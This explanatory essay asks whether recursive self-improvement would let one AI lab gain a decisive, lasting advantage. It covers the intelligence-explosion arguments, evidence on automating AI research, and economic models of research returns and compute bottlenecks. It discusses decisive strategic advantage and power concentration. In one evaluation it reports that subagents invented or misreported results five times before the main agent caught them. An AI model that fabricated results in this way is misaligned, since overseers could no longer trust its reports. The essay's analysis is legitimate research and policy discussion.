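# Recursive self-improvement and the belief that one AI lab will win everything

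## The claim that one lab will break away, and where it comes from

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI. Some people who build, fund or regulate AI expect RSI to make the competition between AI companies winner-take-all. They think the first frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time) whose systems can improve themselves will progress faster than its rivals until none can catch up. They expect that lab to take nearly all the profit or power from AI, even if it started only a few months ahead.

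If the claim is true, competition among several labs is temporary, and a regulator could infer nothing about the industry's final shape from today's low prices and choice of suppliers. A share in the second-best lab would be worth little even if its sales were good, while a share in the eventual winner would be a bargain at almost any price. Large sums already depend on such judgements. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) discusses the current talk of an "intelligence explosion" alongside a plan by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to sell shares to the public at a valuation of $1.4 trillion.

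### Five links

The claim is really five claims in a row, each of which presupposes the ones before it:

1. Automation: AI systems take over the work of AI research.
2. Explosion: the feedback is strong enough to speed itself up, so that each round of improvement comes faster than the last.
3. Breakout: the leading lab pulls away and gains a lead that its rivals cannot close.
4. Control: the lead becomes control of a market, or of more than a market.
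5. Permanence: the control lasts.

Any of these can be true while the next is false. For example, simple software already shows automation without an explosion. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, describes an optimizing compiler, a program that turns source code into faster machine code. Run on its own source code, it might become 50% faster once, but running it again would bring no further gain. He also considers Intel's engineers, who already use computers to design better chips. He guesses that if they had to use machines ten years out of date, the eighteen months that computing speed then took to double would become about nineteen, and that with machines from ten years in the future it would become about seventeen. He says he had no inside knowledge of Intel, but estimating how much the output changes when the input changes is still a good way to find out how strong a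 feedback is.

An explosion may also happen without a breakout. If three labs automate their research within a few months of one another, all three speed up. Followers can also use the leader's progress. Through distillation, they can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one and gain part of a capability without the research that first produced it. They can also study and build on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, from the day of release. Analysts need a common measure to see whether a leader is pulling away. One is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), for which the research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model.

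Even if a lab breaks away and has by far the best model, most customers might be content with a weaker, cheaper one, or the lab might be unable to get enough chips to serve those who want the best. A government might also step in. And a lab that does win control could lose it to a later entrant with more computing power, unless it uses its position to keep such entrants out.

### Good, Yudkowsky and Bostrom

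The five links came from more than one author, and the oldest argument covers only the first two. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that once a machine was good enough, people could use it to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then "clearly occur". People usually quote the version in his *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966), which later writers usually date to 1965. There Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design still better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that such a machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make",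 and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

Good's argument is about what happens once the machine exists, so the missed date does not refute it. But he assumed a machine better than people at everything, which is much more than the labs now report. A system that writes most of a company's code may still be worse than people at choosing which experiments to run. Good also argued only that machines would surpass people, and did not discuss whether one company would pull ahead of the others.

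Even the step to an explosion is open to doubt, as Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, concedes. He borrows a number, *k*, from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons to which one neutron gives rise. Below one, a chain reaction dies out. Above one, it grows. For AI, *k* stands for the return on putting gains in intelligence back into further gains, and he sketches three cases:

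- With *k* below one there is a "fizzle". Each round of work buys less improvement than the last, and the process peters out.
- With *k* slightly above one there is a "combustion". AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of progress in computer science.
- With *k* far above one there is an "explosion". The first system to get lasting returns improves itself quickly, for instance by rewriting its own software or by obtaining much more hardware.

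In the combustion case, AI does a growing share of the research and progress speeds up, but no lab breaks away. Of the three cases, only the explosion favours a single winner.

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI who popularized the term "recursive self-improvement", forecast a "fast, local increase in capability". By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, rather than the years or decades others had in mind. By "local" he meant that one system would become far smarter than anything else around, so his forecast was also about who would win. The economist Robin Hanson disputed that the increase would be local.

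In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explained how a fast takeoff could leave one project dominant. The outcome depends on how long the takeoff lasts and how far the leading project is ahead of the next one. If the takeoff lasts three months and the nearest rival is a year behind, the leader will finish before the rival begins. Bostrom thought a takeoff of minutes to years was more likely than one of decades or centuries, and he compared the likely gap between projects to the years that separated countries in building nuclear weapons or rockets. He concluded that unless the projects collaborated extensively beforehand, one of them would probably go through the takeoff alone and gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others, including states.

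Later writers have broken this argument into conditional steps. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a review of the book, finds that Bostrom often leaves his exact conclusion unstated, and reconstructs his argument as numbered premises. Two of these premises are that somebody will probably develop superintelligence and that, if so, some superintelligent agent will probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The Polarity Problem* considers how likely it is that a single AI, rather than several, ends up in charge, given that at least one power-seeking AI of general ability exists. As in Bostrom's book, much depends on how quickly the first such AI gains power compared with how long the next one takes to appear.

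The same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability when growth is faster. Suppose that some measure of capability doubles every year. A rival six months behind then has about 71% of the leader's capability. If the measure doubles every month instead, the same rival has less than 2%. It is still only six months behind, but for those six months it faces a far stronger opponent. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical essay on how such growth could unfold, gives this widening gap as the reason why RSI makes a winner-take-all contest more likely. This leaves open whether a wide gap that lasts half a year is enough for control.

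### One term, several meanings

Many disputes about RSI arise because people use the term for very different things. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026), some AI companies count any feedback from AI into the improvement of models, while others count only a fully autonomous process. The experts in the article are similarly divided. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, says that a kind of RSI has been going on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, describes an AI that designs its successor, which designs the next, at a pace no human team could match.

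Yudkowsky originally used "recursive self-improvement" in a narrow sense. He argued that an AI does not change itself by writing a chess program. But if it is asked to write a better version of the algorithm that stores its own memories, it can adopt the result and become a better thinker, including at the next task of this kind. He rejected the reply that humanity had been improving itself ever since it invented farming, because farming freed more people to be inventors but did not rewrite their brains. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys the types of self-improving software and likewise gives the recursive type its own definitions.

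At the other extreme, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* deliberately defines the term very broadly. It covers everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes both systems that edit their own files and systems that build an entirely new model. The term applies even if the gains soon run out.

With such a range of meanings, two people can disagree about whether RSI has begun and both be right. One may be thinking of the code that AI already writes, and the other of the fact that no AI system can build its successor without substantial human involvement, which was true in June 2026 according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. *인간 없어도 AI가 알아서 다 한다?*, an August 2026 article in the Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun, reports that companies advertising their technology and critics warning about its pace both use the term as it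 suits them. It also describes complaints that firms now present ordinary automated coding as RSI. In the same article, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, declares that the "singularity", the point past which people can hardly predict what comes next, has already begun. The computer scientist Stuart Russell doubts that Altman believes this, and Bostrom thinks that RSI is only beginning to emerge, because current systems cannot keep learning.

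An argument about recursive self-improvement goes wrong when its evidence supports the weak sense of the term but its conclusion requires the strong one. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that at his company xAI "every successive model is built by the one before it", but added that the process was not yet fully automated. A listener who misses that qualification will think AI already builds its successors without human help. Confusing the two senses can also lead people who fear the strong kind to oppose the weak kind. *Iron Makes Iron*, a November 2026 essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion to prevent this confusion. The essay supports laws against letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no human oversight, but objects to policies that treat every use of AI to improve AI as a danger, since researchers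 have long used AI this way.

From here on, RSI has the broad meaning given at the start, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do that work better. It may involve many human researchers or few. "Full" RSI is the same loop without human researchers. An intelligence explosion is RSI in which each round of improvement comes faster than the last. A breakout happens when one lab uses RSI to gain a lead that its rivals cannot close. By these definitions, RSI can be under way at several companies without an explosion or a breakout at any of them.

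### Why confidence in the first link does not carry to the last

Suppose somebody thinks each of the five links is likely and gives each a probability of 0.8. The probability that all five hold is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, so this person should think the whole claim is more likely false than true. If a lab then publishes figures that make them certain of automation, the first probability rises to 1 and the product to 0.41. More evidence about automation alone can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the other four links.

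These figures are only illustrations, and multiplying them is valid only if each probability is conditional on the links before it. The probability of a breakout should therefore assume that AI has taken over the research and an explosion has started, which can make it very different from the overall probability. Suppose that, once research is automated, an explosion has a probability of 0.5, and that a breakout has a probability of 0.7 with an explosion and 0.1 without one. The overall probability of a breakout is then 0.4. The probability of an explosion followed by a breakout is 0.5 times 0.7, or 0.35, but somebody who uses the overall figure multiplies 0.5 by 0.4 and gets 0.2. A sceptic who treats the links as independent will therefore often get too low a number.

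By September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all described AI doing a growing part of the work on their models. These reports make automation more credible, but they make the claim that one lab will break away somewhat less credible, since a lab gains little on its rivals from a method they are adopting at the same time.

The product also leaves out other ways one lab could become dominant. A company might get there through money or state backing, without an intelligence explosion. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical cases that a gradual takeoff could also give one project a decisive lead. He later added a note saying that his original argument contained "a big mistake".

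## Which research work AI would have to take over

Automation, the link the other four depend on, covers several kinds of work. To make a frontier model, a lab chooses research questions, designs experiments, writes the code for them, runs them and reads the results. It then decides which findings to use in the final training run, which takes far more computing power (compute) than a typical experiment, and checks the finished model. AI now does most of the coding and much of the work of running experiments, while people still make most of the decisions about which questions to study and which findings to use.

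### From research question to finished model

People still choose the research questions. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, October 2026), from the research organisation RAND, reports that no system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda. AI can produce many ideas, but somebody has to pick out the good ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives an example from mathematics in issue 455 of his newsletter, *Import AI* (May 2026). A team used a Google model on about 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which the team thought interesting. The team also started with existing problems, whereas a lab has to work out which problems are worth its time.

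Designing experiments is often routine. Many experiments repeat an earlier one with a few settings changed, and software can choose which settings to vary. In his March 2026 Interconnects essay *Lossy self-improvement*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to take over such choices altogether. Deciding what evidence would settle an open question is harder, and people still do it much better than AI.

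AI has gone furthest in writing code. Sarma and colleagues report that several frontier labs say AI generates most of their new code. Anthropic tests how much a model can speed up the program that trains a small language model. A human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the program four times faster. Clark reports that Claude Opus 4 made it 2.9 times faster on average in May 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview made it 52 times faster in April 2026. It helps that a program's speed is easy to measure.

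AI can also run experiments and find the numbers in the output. CORE-Bench tests whether AI can install and run the code behind a published paper and answer questions about the results. The best score rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025, but on papers whose results were already known. On a question nobody has answered yet, an agent (an AI system that uses software tools to carry out long tasks by itself) can run every experiment correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion.

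There is much less evidence about what goes into the final training run. The closest test is PostTrainBench, which gives an agent ten hours and one chip to improve a small open-weight model. It covers only post-training, the later part of training, which turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. The best score was 23.2% when the test came out in March 2026. By August, Locus, a research system from the startup Intology that runs on Claude Opus 5, had reached 44.7%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 468*. The small models' developers released their own post-trained versions, which score 51.1%. Locus passed the human baseline when it had over 4,000 hours of chip time on Intology's own variant of the test.

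The comparison favors the agents, because each run tunes a model for one benchmark, while the developers' versions have to do many things well. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of post-training is in getting the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. He thinks the best researchers are those who can make many ideas work together in one model.

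Engineers also increasingly let AI write the tests for new code and check the code itself. But a lab also has to judge whether a model will be more useful to people, and a model with a lower prediction error isn't always the one that users find more productive. Mistakes in checking would matter more if the loop ran many times without people. Clark imagines a 99.9% accurate technique for keeping AI's aims in line with human ones. If the errors compound, accuracy falls to about 95% after 50 generations of models and about 60% after 500.

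### A test on two unpublished papers

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve, so they don't measure whether it can choose what to research. Some developers instead send AI-written papers to conferences, but acceptance is partly luck. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and the results imply that a new committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only those accepted.

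In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a strong paper that was not yet public, then asked the researchers who wrote the paper to grade the agent's work. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One was about whether researchers can break a language model's "persona", its stable pattern of behaviour, into separate traits and control them by changing the model's parameters. The other was about creating an alarm that goes off when a model that makes predictions from tables of data becomes less accurate because the new data differ from the old.

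Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had its own computer, web access, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, and separate credits for the chips that ran its experiments. It could pass work to subagents and ask AI tools to review its drafts. Each agent had 120 hours, but the researchers added another 24 when both handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated a "weak reject". The researchers intervened in two other ways, by fixing a fault in the software that ran the agents and by asking for a more readable rewrite.

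The agents handled the engineering well, although nine of eleven coauthors had predicted before the test that they would get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents surveyed the literature, fixed problems on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Both graders also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas.

After that, the agents gave up on good ideas too soon. The agent with the persona question planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours, after tests too small to be conclusive. It then wrote a paper arguing that the alarm could not exist. The agents' own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and they responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started over, although both finished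 with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. Both papers also exceeded the page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread.

The original authors rejected both papers, giving the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who graded the persona paper, thought its methods were bizarre and seemed to have been chosen after the fact. Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto objected to the other paper's main conclusion, because the failure of a few signals does not show that no signal can work. Both graders found the writing hard to follow. The persona paper did have one somewhat interesting result, which was that a model trained only on the style of harmful answers did not go on to behave badly more widely.

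The agents do not seem to have cheated. Subagents invented or misreported results on five occasions, and the main agent caught it each time. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the test on the alarm question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent had the opposite problem with its budget. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left to test the most promising one properly. Its paper made no new contribution either, so the failure was not limited to one model or one piece of software.

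Two rejections are weak evidence of how often such agents fail, since an agent that succeeded half the time would still fail on both papers a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence because the same mistakes appeared in all five runs, including two pilots.

The graders knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. By their own account, some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Nobody gave a human researcher the same six days, so the test can't show how a person would have done under the same limits. The test also didn't include Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted what that model can do in frontier AI research. The team plans to repeat the test with Fable 5 and Opus 5.

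It is also unclear how long this weakness will last. The AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human graders later stressed, but listed them alongside minor ones. If an AI reviewer could reliably tell good research from bad, a lab could use its verdicts to train AI to do better research, and progress might be quick. Since both papers were bad, nobody can tell whether these reviewers recognise quality or reject everything.

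### How far engineering alone can go

The test doesn't show how much of the progress at frontier labs depends on research of this kind. Clark thinks less of it does than people assume. In May 2026 he estimated a chance of over 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028. He did not expect this in 2026, and thought it would probably happen with a small model before a frontier one.

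As Clark describes AI research, someone occasionally has an idea that changes the whole field, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the time, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger and fix what breaks. AI has improved fastest at this second kind of work. Much of it consists of jobs that take a person a few hours, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of tasks that take a skilled person around twelve hours. Clark concludes that AI could advance itself without original ideas, though more slowly. He concedes that AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, and that it isn't clear how much of research, as opposed to engineering, it can automate.

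Clark's contrast between rare inspiration and plentiful hard work leaves out ordinary research judgement. The agents in the NeurIPS test failed because they used too little data, abandoned ideas after one poor result, and did not start again when their approach was failing. Avoiding these mistakes would not have required an invention like the transformer. Scaling up a model and finding out what broke also takes this kind of judgement, though a lab doing that has a working system to compare with.

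By August, Clark was if anything more confident. After the Locus result, he wrote that AI can do much more AI research than people think, and guessed that a system would beat the human score on PostTrainBench before the end of 2026. In *Import AI 469*, he found signs of creative intuition in Fable's results on DiG-bench, a set of 70 games whose unwritten rules a model has to discover. Both results are evidence against the idea that AI can only follow instructions. But the designers of both tests had defined success in advance, and the NeurIPS questions gave the agents no such definition.

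Lambert accepts that AI is improving AI, but he thinks friction will keep the process from running away. He argues that runaway recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which models keep producing better models, each round brings a bigger gain than the last, and the process doesn't lose efficiency. He instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which the process weakens over time.

One source of friction is that agents are good at improving a single number, while a leading model has to improve on many at once. Lambert remembers that when he was a doctoral student, people were excited about AutoML, which was meant to find better model designs automatically, but it never changed his job.

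Another is that extra agents add less and less. Copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas, and somebody has to direct them. A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some can manage thirty or forty, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design about how much faster a job can get when only part of it is sped up. If people still have to do a tenth of the work at their old pace, the whole job can never go more than ten times faster, however many agents do the rest. Clark would reply that AI systems are learning to manage other AI systems, but Lambert expects those managers to run into the same limit.

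He also doubts that a company would leave billions of dollars' worth of compute entirely to AI. This is the weakest of his reasons, and he calls it a minor friction. A lab that came to trust its agents could let them control more of its compute.

Lambert and Clark reach different conclusions, but both expect AI to take over the engineering. Lambert expects it to go on to basic model research, including some choices of model design. However, he thinks new kinds of AI, such as models that keep learning after their training ends, need discoveries that the agents doing this work won't make. Clark thinks progress can continue for a good while without such discoveries.

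In *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, February 2026), Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, asks the reader to assume that much of AI research is software engineering and that AI will soon do a great deal of it, so his essay is not independent evidence for either claim. He uses these assumptions to show how different the results could be. In the more modest scenario, AI improves faster but in familiar ways, and most people hardly notice. Ball compares this to a car going 300 miles an hour instead of 200, a difference that someone at the roadside might not see. He compares the other scenario to a car that learns to fly, where the engineers can explain what the car did but did not do it themselves. Ball says that nobody knows which is coming, and either could follow a lab's announcement that it has automated its research.

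He expected the labs' effective workforces to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, with AI making up nearly all of the total. If Lambert is right about extra agents, research would increase by much less than the workforce.

### Where researchers disagree

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs, and nine were academics. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI first speeds up researchers, then handles parts of projects by itself, and finally runs the whole research cycle. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

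They disagreed about how hard the last step is. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder. Two of them thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad, which is where the agents in the NeurIPS test later went wrong. Researchers at frontier labs mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One professor, however, saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student. Frontier-lab scientists also disagreed with each other. One thought a model that was really good at coding would need little more to be good at AI research, while another expected only gradual change.

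Each side had an explanation for the other's view. Lab researchers said they had watched one sceptical argument after another turn out wrong. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, and some sceptics pointed out that labs have investors to impress. These explanations don't show who is right. The expectation that AI would take over coding first has held up, but the interviews can't establish whether the other predictions are correct. The interviewees also weren't a representative sample of the field. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and found ten of the 25 they interviewed through personal contacts and recommendations.

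Six participants worried that automated research would concentrate power. One, a former frontier-lab researcher, feared that the first company to automate research would gain permanent control over the future of AI development. Half of the twenty who gave a clear view expected labs to keep such systems for their own use. If they are right, outsiders will find it harder to tell how far automation has gone.

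### Telling AI-written code from an AI-built successor

Outsiders lack the most useful figures. Sarma and colleagues found that neither the frontier labs nor the big hardware makers systematically report how much of their research AI does. These companies also don't regularly report how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how much of the improvement in their models comes from AI's ideas. Without that last figure, outsiders can't tell whether AI is coming up with good ideas or only carrying them out.

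What the labs do publish is mostly about code, and the usual mistake is to take "AI writes most of the code" as proof that "AI builds its successor", or soon will. A lab's share of AI-written code could reach 100% while people still chose every question, approved every large experiment and decided when the model was ready. To test a claim that AI has built its successor, ask:

1. Did AI choose what to work on? A list of tasks from a researcher does not count.
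2. Did AI decide what evidence would settle the question, and did it drop failing approaches by itself?
3. Did AI decide how to divide the compute, including what went into the final training run?
4. Did AI make a complete frontier model? A small model, or one part of a large one, is a much easier job.
5. Did outside experts confirm that the new model is better, on more than the benchmark that the AI was trying to improve?
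6. How often did people step in, and can anyone else read the record?
7. Is the new model better than the old one at making the next? If not, the process may stop after one round.

These questions can be applied to OpenAI's July 2026 announcement that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page document on safety and capabilities that OpenAI published with the models does not mention this. The answer to the fourth question is no, because Sol only helped with one part of training a smaller model. The announcement leaves most of the other questions unanswered.

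## How strong the feedback would have to be

Even if a lab handed all of its research to AI, including the choice of questions, its progress would not necessarily keep accelerating. Better AI lets the lab run more AI researchers, or better ones, on the chips it already has. But a lab can find each idea only once, and it usually finds the easy ones first. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), an economic model of the process, gives two examples of easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. If the next improvement takes twice as much work and the AI workforce has grown by only half, progress slows.

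### The threshold

Let A be the level of a lab's software, measured by how much AI work the lab gets out of a given amount of computing power. Let R be the total research effort that has gone into that software so far. Economists who study innovation often assume that A is proportional to R^r. The exponent r is the returns to research effort, the number of times A doubles when R doubles. Doubling the software level takes twice the cumulative effort if r is 1, and four times if r is 0.5.

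In general, A doubles when R grows by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But once AI does all the research, effort per month is proportional to A, and after every doubling the lab has twice as much of it. The next doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(-(r-1)/r)

times as long as the last one.

If r is 1.2, the next doubling takes 1.78 times as much work, but twice the workforce does it, so it takes about 0.89 times as long and progress speeds up. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, so even the doubled workforce needs about 1.35 times as long and progress slows down. The threshold is r = 1, where the extra work and the extra workers cancel out.

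Small differences in these ratios add up over many doublings. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark are among the authors of a September 2026 paper on the subject. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use an estimate that software improvements alone now double the efficiency of training about every 4.5 months. If the first doubling after full automation also takes 4.5 months, the time for ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times better, depends heavily on r:

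| r | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long as the last | about 20 years |
| 1 | as long as the last | 45 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long as the last | about 28 months |

This calculation assumes that the lab's hardware stays fixed, that AI does all the research and that r stays the same. It also leaves out feedback between labs. In practice, the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). An r of 0.7 would therefore mean only that better software could not keep speeding up AI progress without more chips, not that progress is about to slow down.

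An r below 1 doesn't rule out a burst of progress either, because effort would jump when AI took over the research. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) a day. They put a researcher's working day at about 500,000 tokens, so that output would equal the work of about 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. They assume that expert-level AI would need no more computing power to run than today's models.

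Suppose Lambert is right about extra agents, and effective research effort rises only tenfold. With r at 0.7, the first doubling then takes about two weeks, and the pace falls back to its old level after about eight doublings, which take roughly a year. By then the software is some 200 times better, compared with about six times better had it continued at the old pace. A lab could therefore pull far ahead of its rivals for a time, even if the feedback is too weak to sustain the faster pace.

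### Estimates of r

The most cited estimates come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data on three subfields of AI research. As Chan and colleagues report them, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% credible intervals are much wider, at 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values below the threshold, at which progress would slow down.

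Chan and colleagues average the central estimates and calculate that, after full automation, each doubling would take 76% as long as the last. Progress would be ten times faster within about a year and a half. Their equation is slightly more general than the one above. In it, λ is how much the pace of discovery rises with the number of researchers working at the same time, β is how quickly ideas get harder to find, and r is λ divided by β. The simple version above is the case where λ is 1.

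Their average for λ is 1.40, so twice as many researchers would make considerably more than twice as much progress per month. That is hard to reconcile with one of the frictions they list, that researchers duplicate one another's work. If r stays the same but λ is 1, each doubling takes about 82% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months. Progress still accelerates, though more slowly, so whether r is above 1 matters more than the exact value of λ.

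The data behind r are poor, as Chan and colleagues explain. Ho and Whitfill had to estimate research effort from the number of people who had published papers in a field. If they defined the field too narrowly, they missed people in neighbouring fields whose work also helped. The data also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to software may have come from hardware. The transformer, for example, improves performance a lot in large training runs but only a little in small ones. With fixed hardware, r could therefore be lower than the historical figure. It could also be higher, because most estimates leave out improvements in post-training and in the tools that models use.

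The number of AI researchers a lab can run depends on how efficiently it can run a trained model, but the available estimates of r are based on the efficiency of training. Nobody knows whether research yields similar returns in both. Economists have also tested such equations on industries that grow by a few percent a year, much more slowly than AI would improve in an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate r differently, by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. They take both to be about threefold a year, so r is about 1, right on the threshold. This method is only valid while growth is steady. It also depends heavily on which estimate of software progress they choose, and they list several. If research inputs triple every year, these estimates imply the following values of r:

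| Estimated yearly gain in software efficiency | Implied r |
|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pretraining, small models) | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pretraining, frontier scale) | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold (all of training) | 1.14 |
| 10-fold (all of training, a 2026 estimate) | 2.1 |

The growth of research inputs is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Counting this compute would raise estimates of input growth and lower estimates of r, but nobody outside the labs knows how much they spend on it.

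Estimates on both sides of 1 are therefore easy to find. Even if they agreed, that would be weak evidence, because the same few people produced many of them. Whitfill, for example, worked on the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, on *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, and on the main study of the compute bottleneck.

### When chips for experiments run short

The threshold calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers do twice as much research, but they all need chips for their experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

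Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, model research effort as a combination of compute for experiments and labour, human or artificial. They describe how easily one can replace the other with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is high, good researchers can make up for scarce chips, for instance by learning more from small experiments. When it is low, extra researchers mostly wait for chips. Suppose that compute and labour matter equally at the start and that the compute stays fixed. Total research effort then grows like this:

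| σ | With 10 times the labour | With 100 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | none |
| 2 | 4.3 times | 30 times | none |

With σ at 0.5, even millions of AI researchers could only double the research effort. Once the lab reaches that limit, each further doubling of the software takes 2^(1/r) times as long as the last. Even with r at 1.2, that is 1.78 times as long, so there is no explosion. With σ at 1, doubling the workforce raises research effort by only 41%, so r would have to be above 2 for progress to speed up, and none of the central estimates is that high. With σ at 2, research effort eventually depends almost entirely on labour, and the threshold returns to 1.

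Better software might also reduce the compute each experiment needs. Suppose a lab has enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as the final training run. If it doubles the efficiency of training, it can run each experiment with half the chips, and so run 200 of them. Compute for experiments then effectively grows along with the workforce, so it is no longer a bottleneck. But perhaps an experiment is only informative if it uses at least 1% of the compute of the final run. In that case, the lab can still run only 100 experiments, because the final run uses as many chips as before to train a better model.

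Chan and colleagues therefore think a great deal depends on whether experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that software alone cannot produce an explosion. They might have to, because some methods that work in small models matter much less in large ones, and vice versa. But researchers already use very small training runs to predict the results of much larger ones, and AI might improve these predictions.

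Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues, whose team includes both of them, call the findings inconclusive. A lab could get better evidence by randomly giving some teams extra researchers and others extra compute. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers instead how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

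Tasks that only people can do may also slow the loop, as Amdahl's law implies. But if the share of the work left to people shrinks from a tenth to a twentieth and then a fortieth, the limit on the speed-up rises from ten times to twenty and then forty. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds this into a growth model. In the model, research capacity eventually grows at the slower of two rates: the rate at which effective compute grows and the rate at which the share of work left to people shrinks. An explosion is therefore possible before automation is complete, if automation keeps advancing fast enough. Nobody has the data to say how fast that would be for AI research.

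Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues report that from 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even today's rate of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and programming, because software can check the answers quickly. AI research has some of the same advantage, since an agent can make a change and measure the result. In biology, a model may have to wait for laboratory experiments to test its answers.

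### How close today's loop is to the threshold

AI doesn't yet do all the research, so a value of r above 1 would not show that progress is already self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is with the current mix of people and AI. They ask whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if human labour and compute stayed constant, and they trace the effects of one improvement around the loop.

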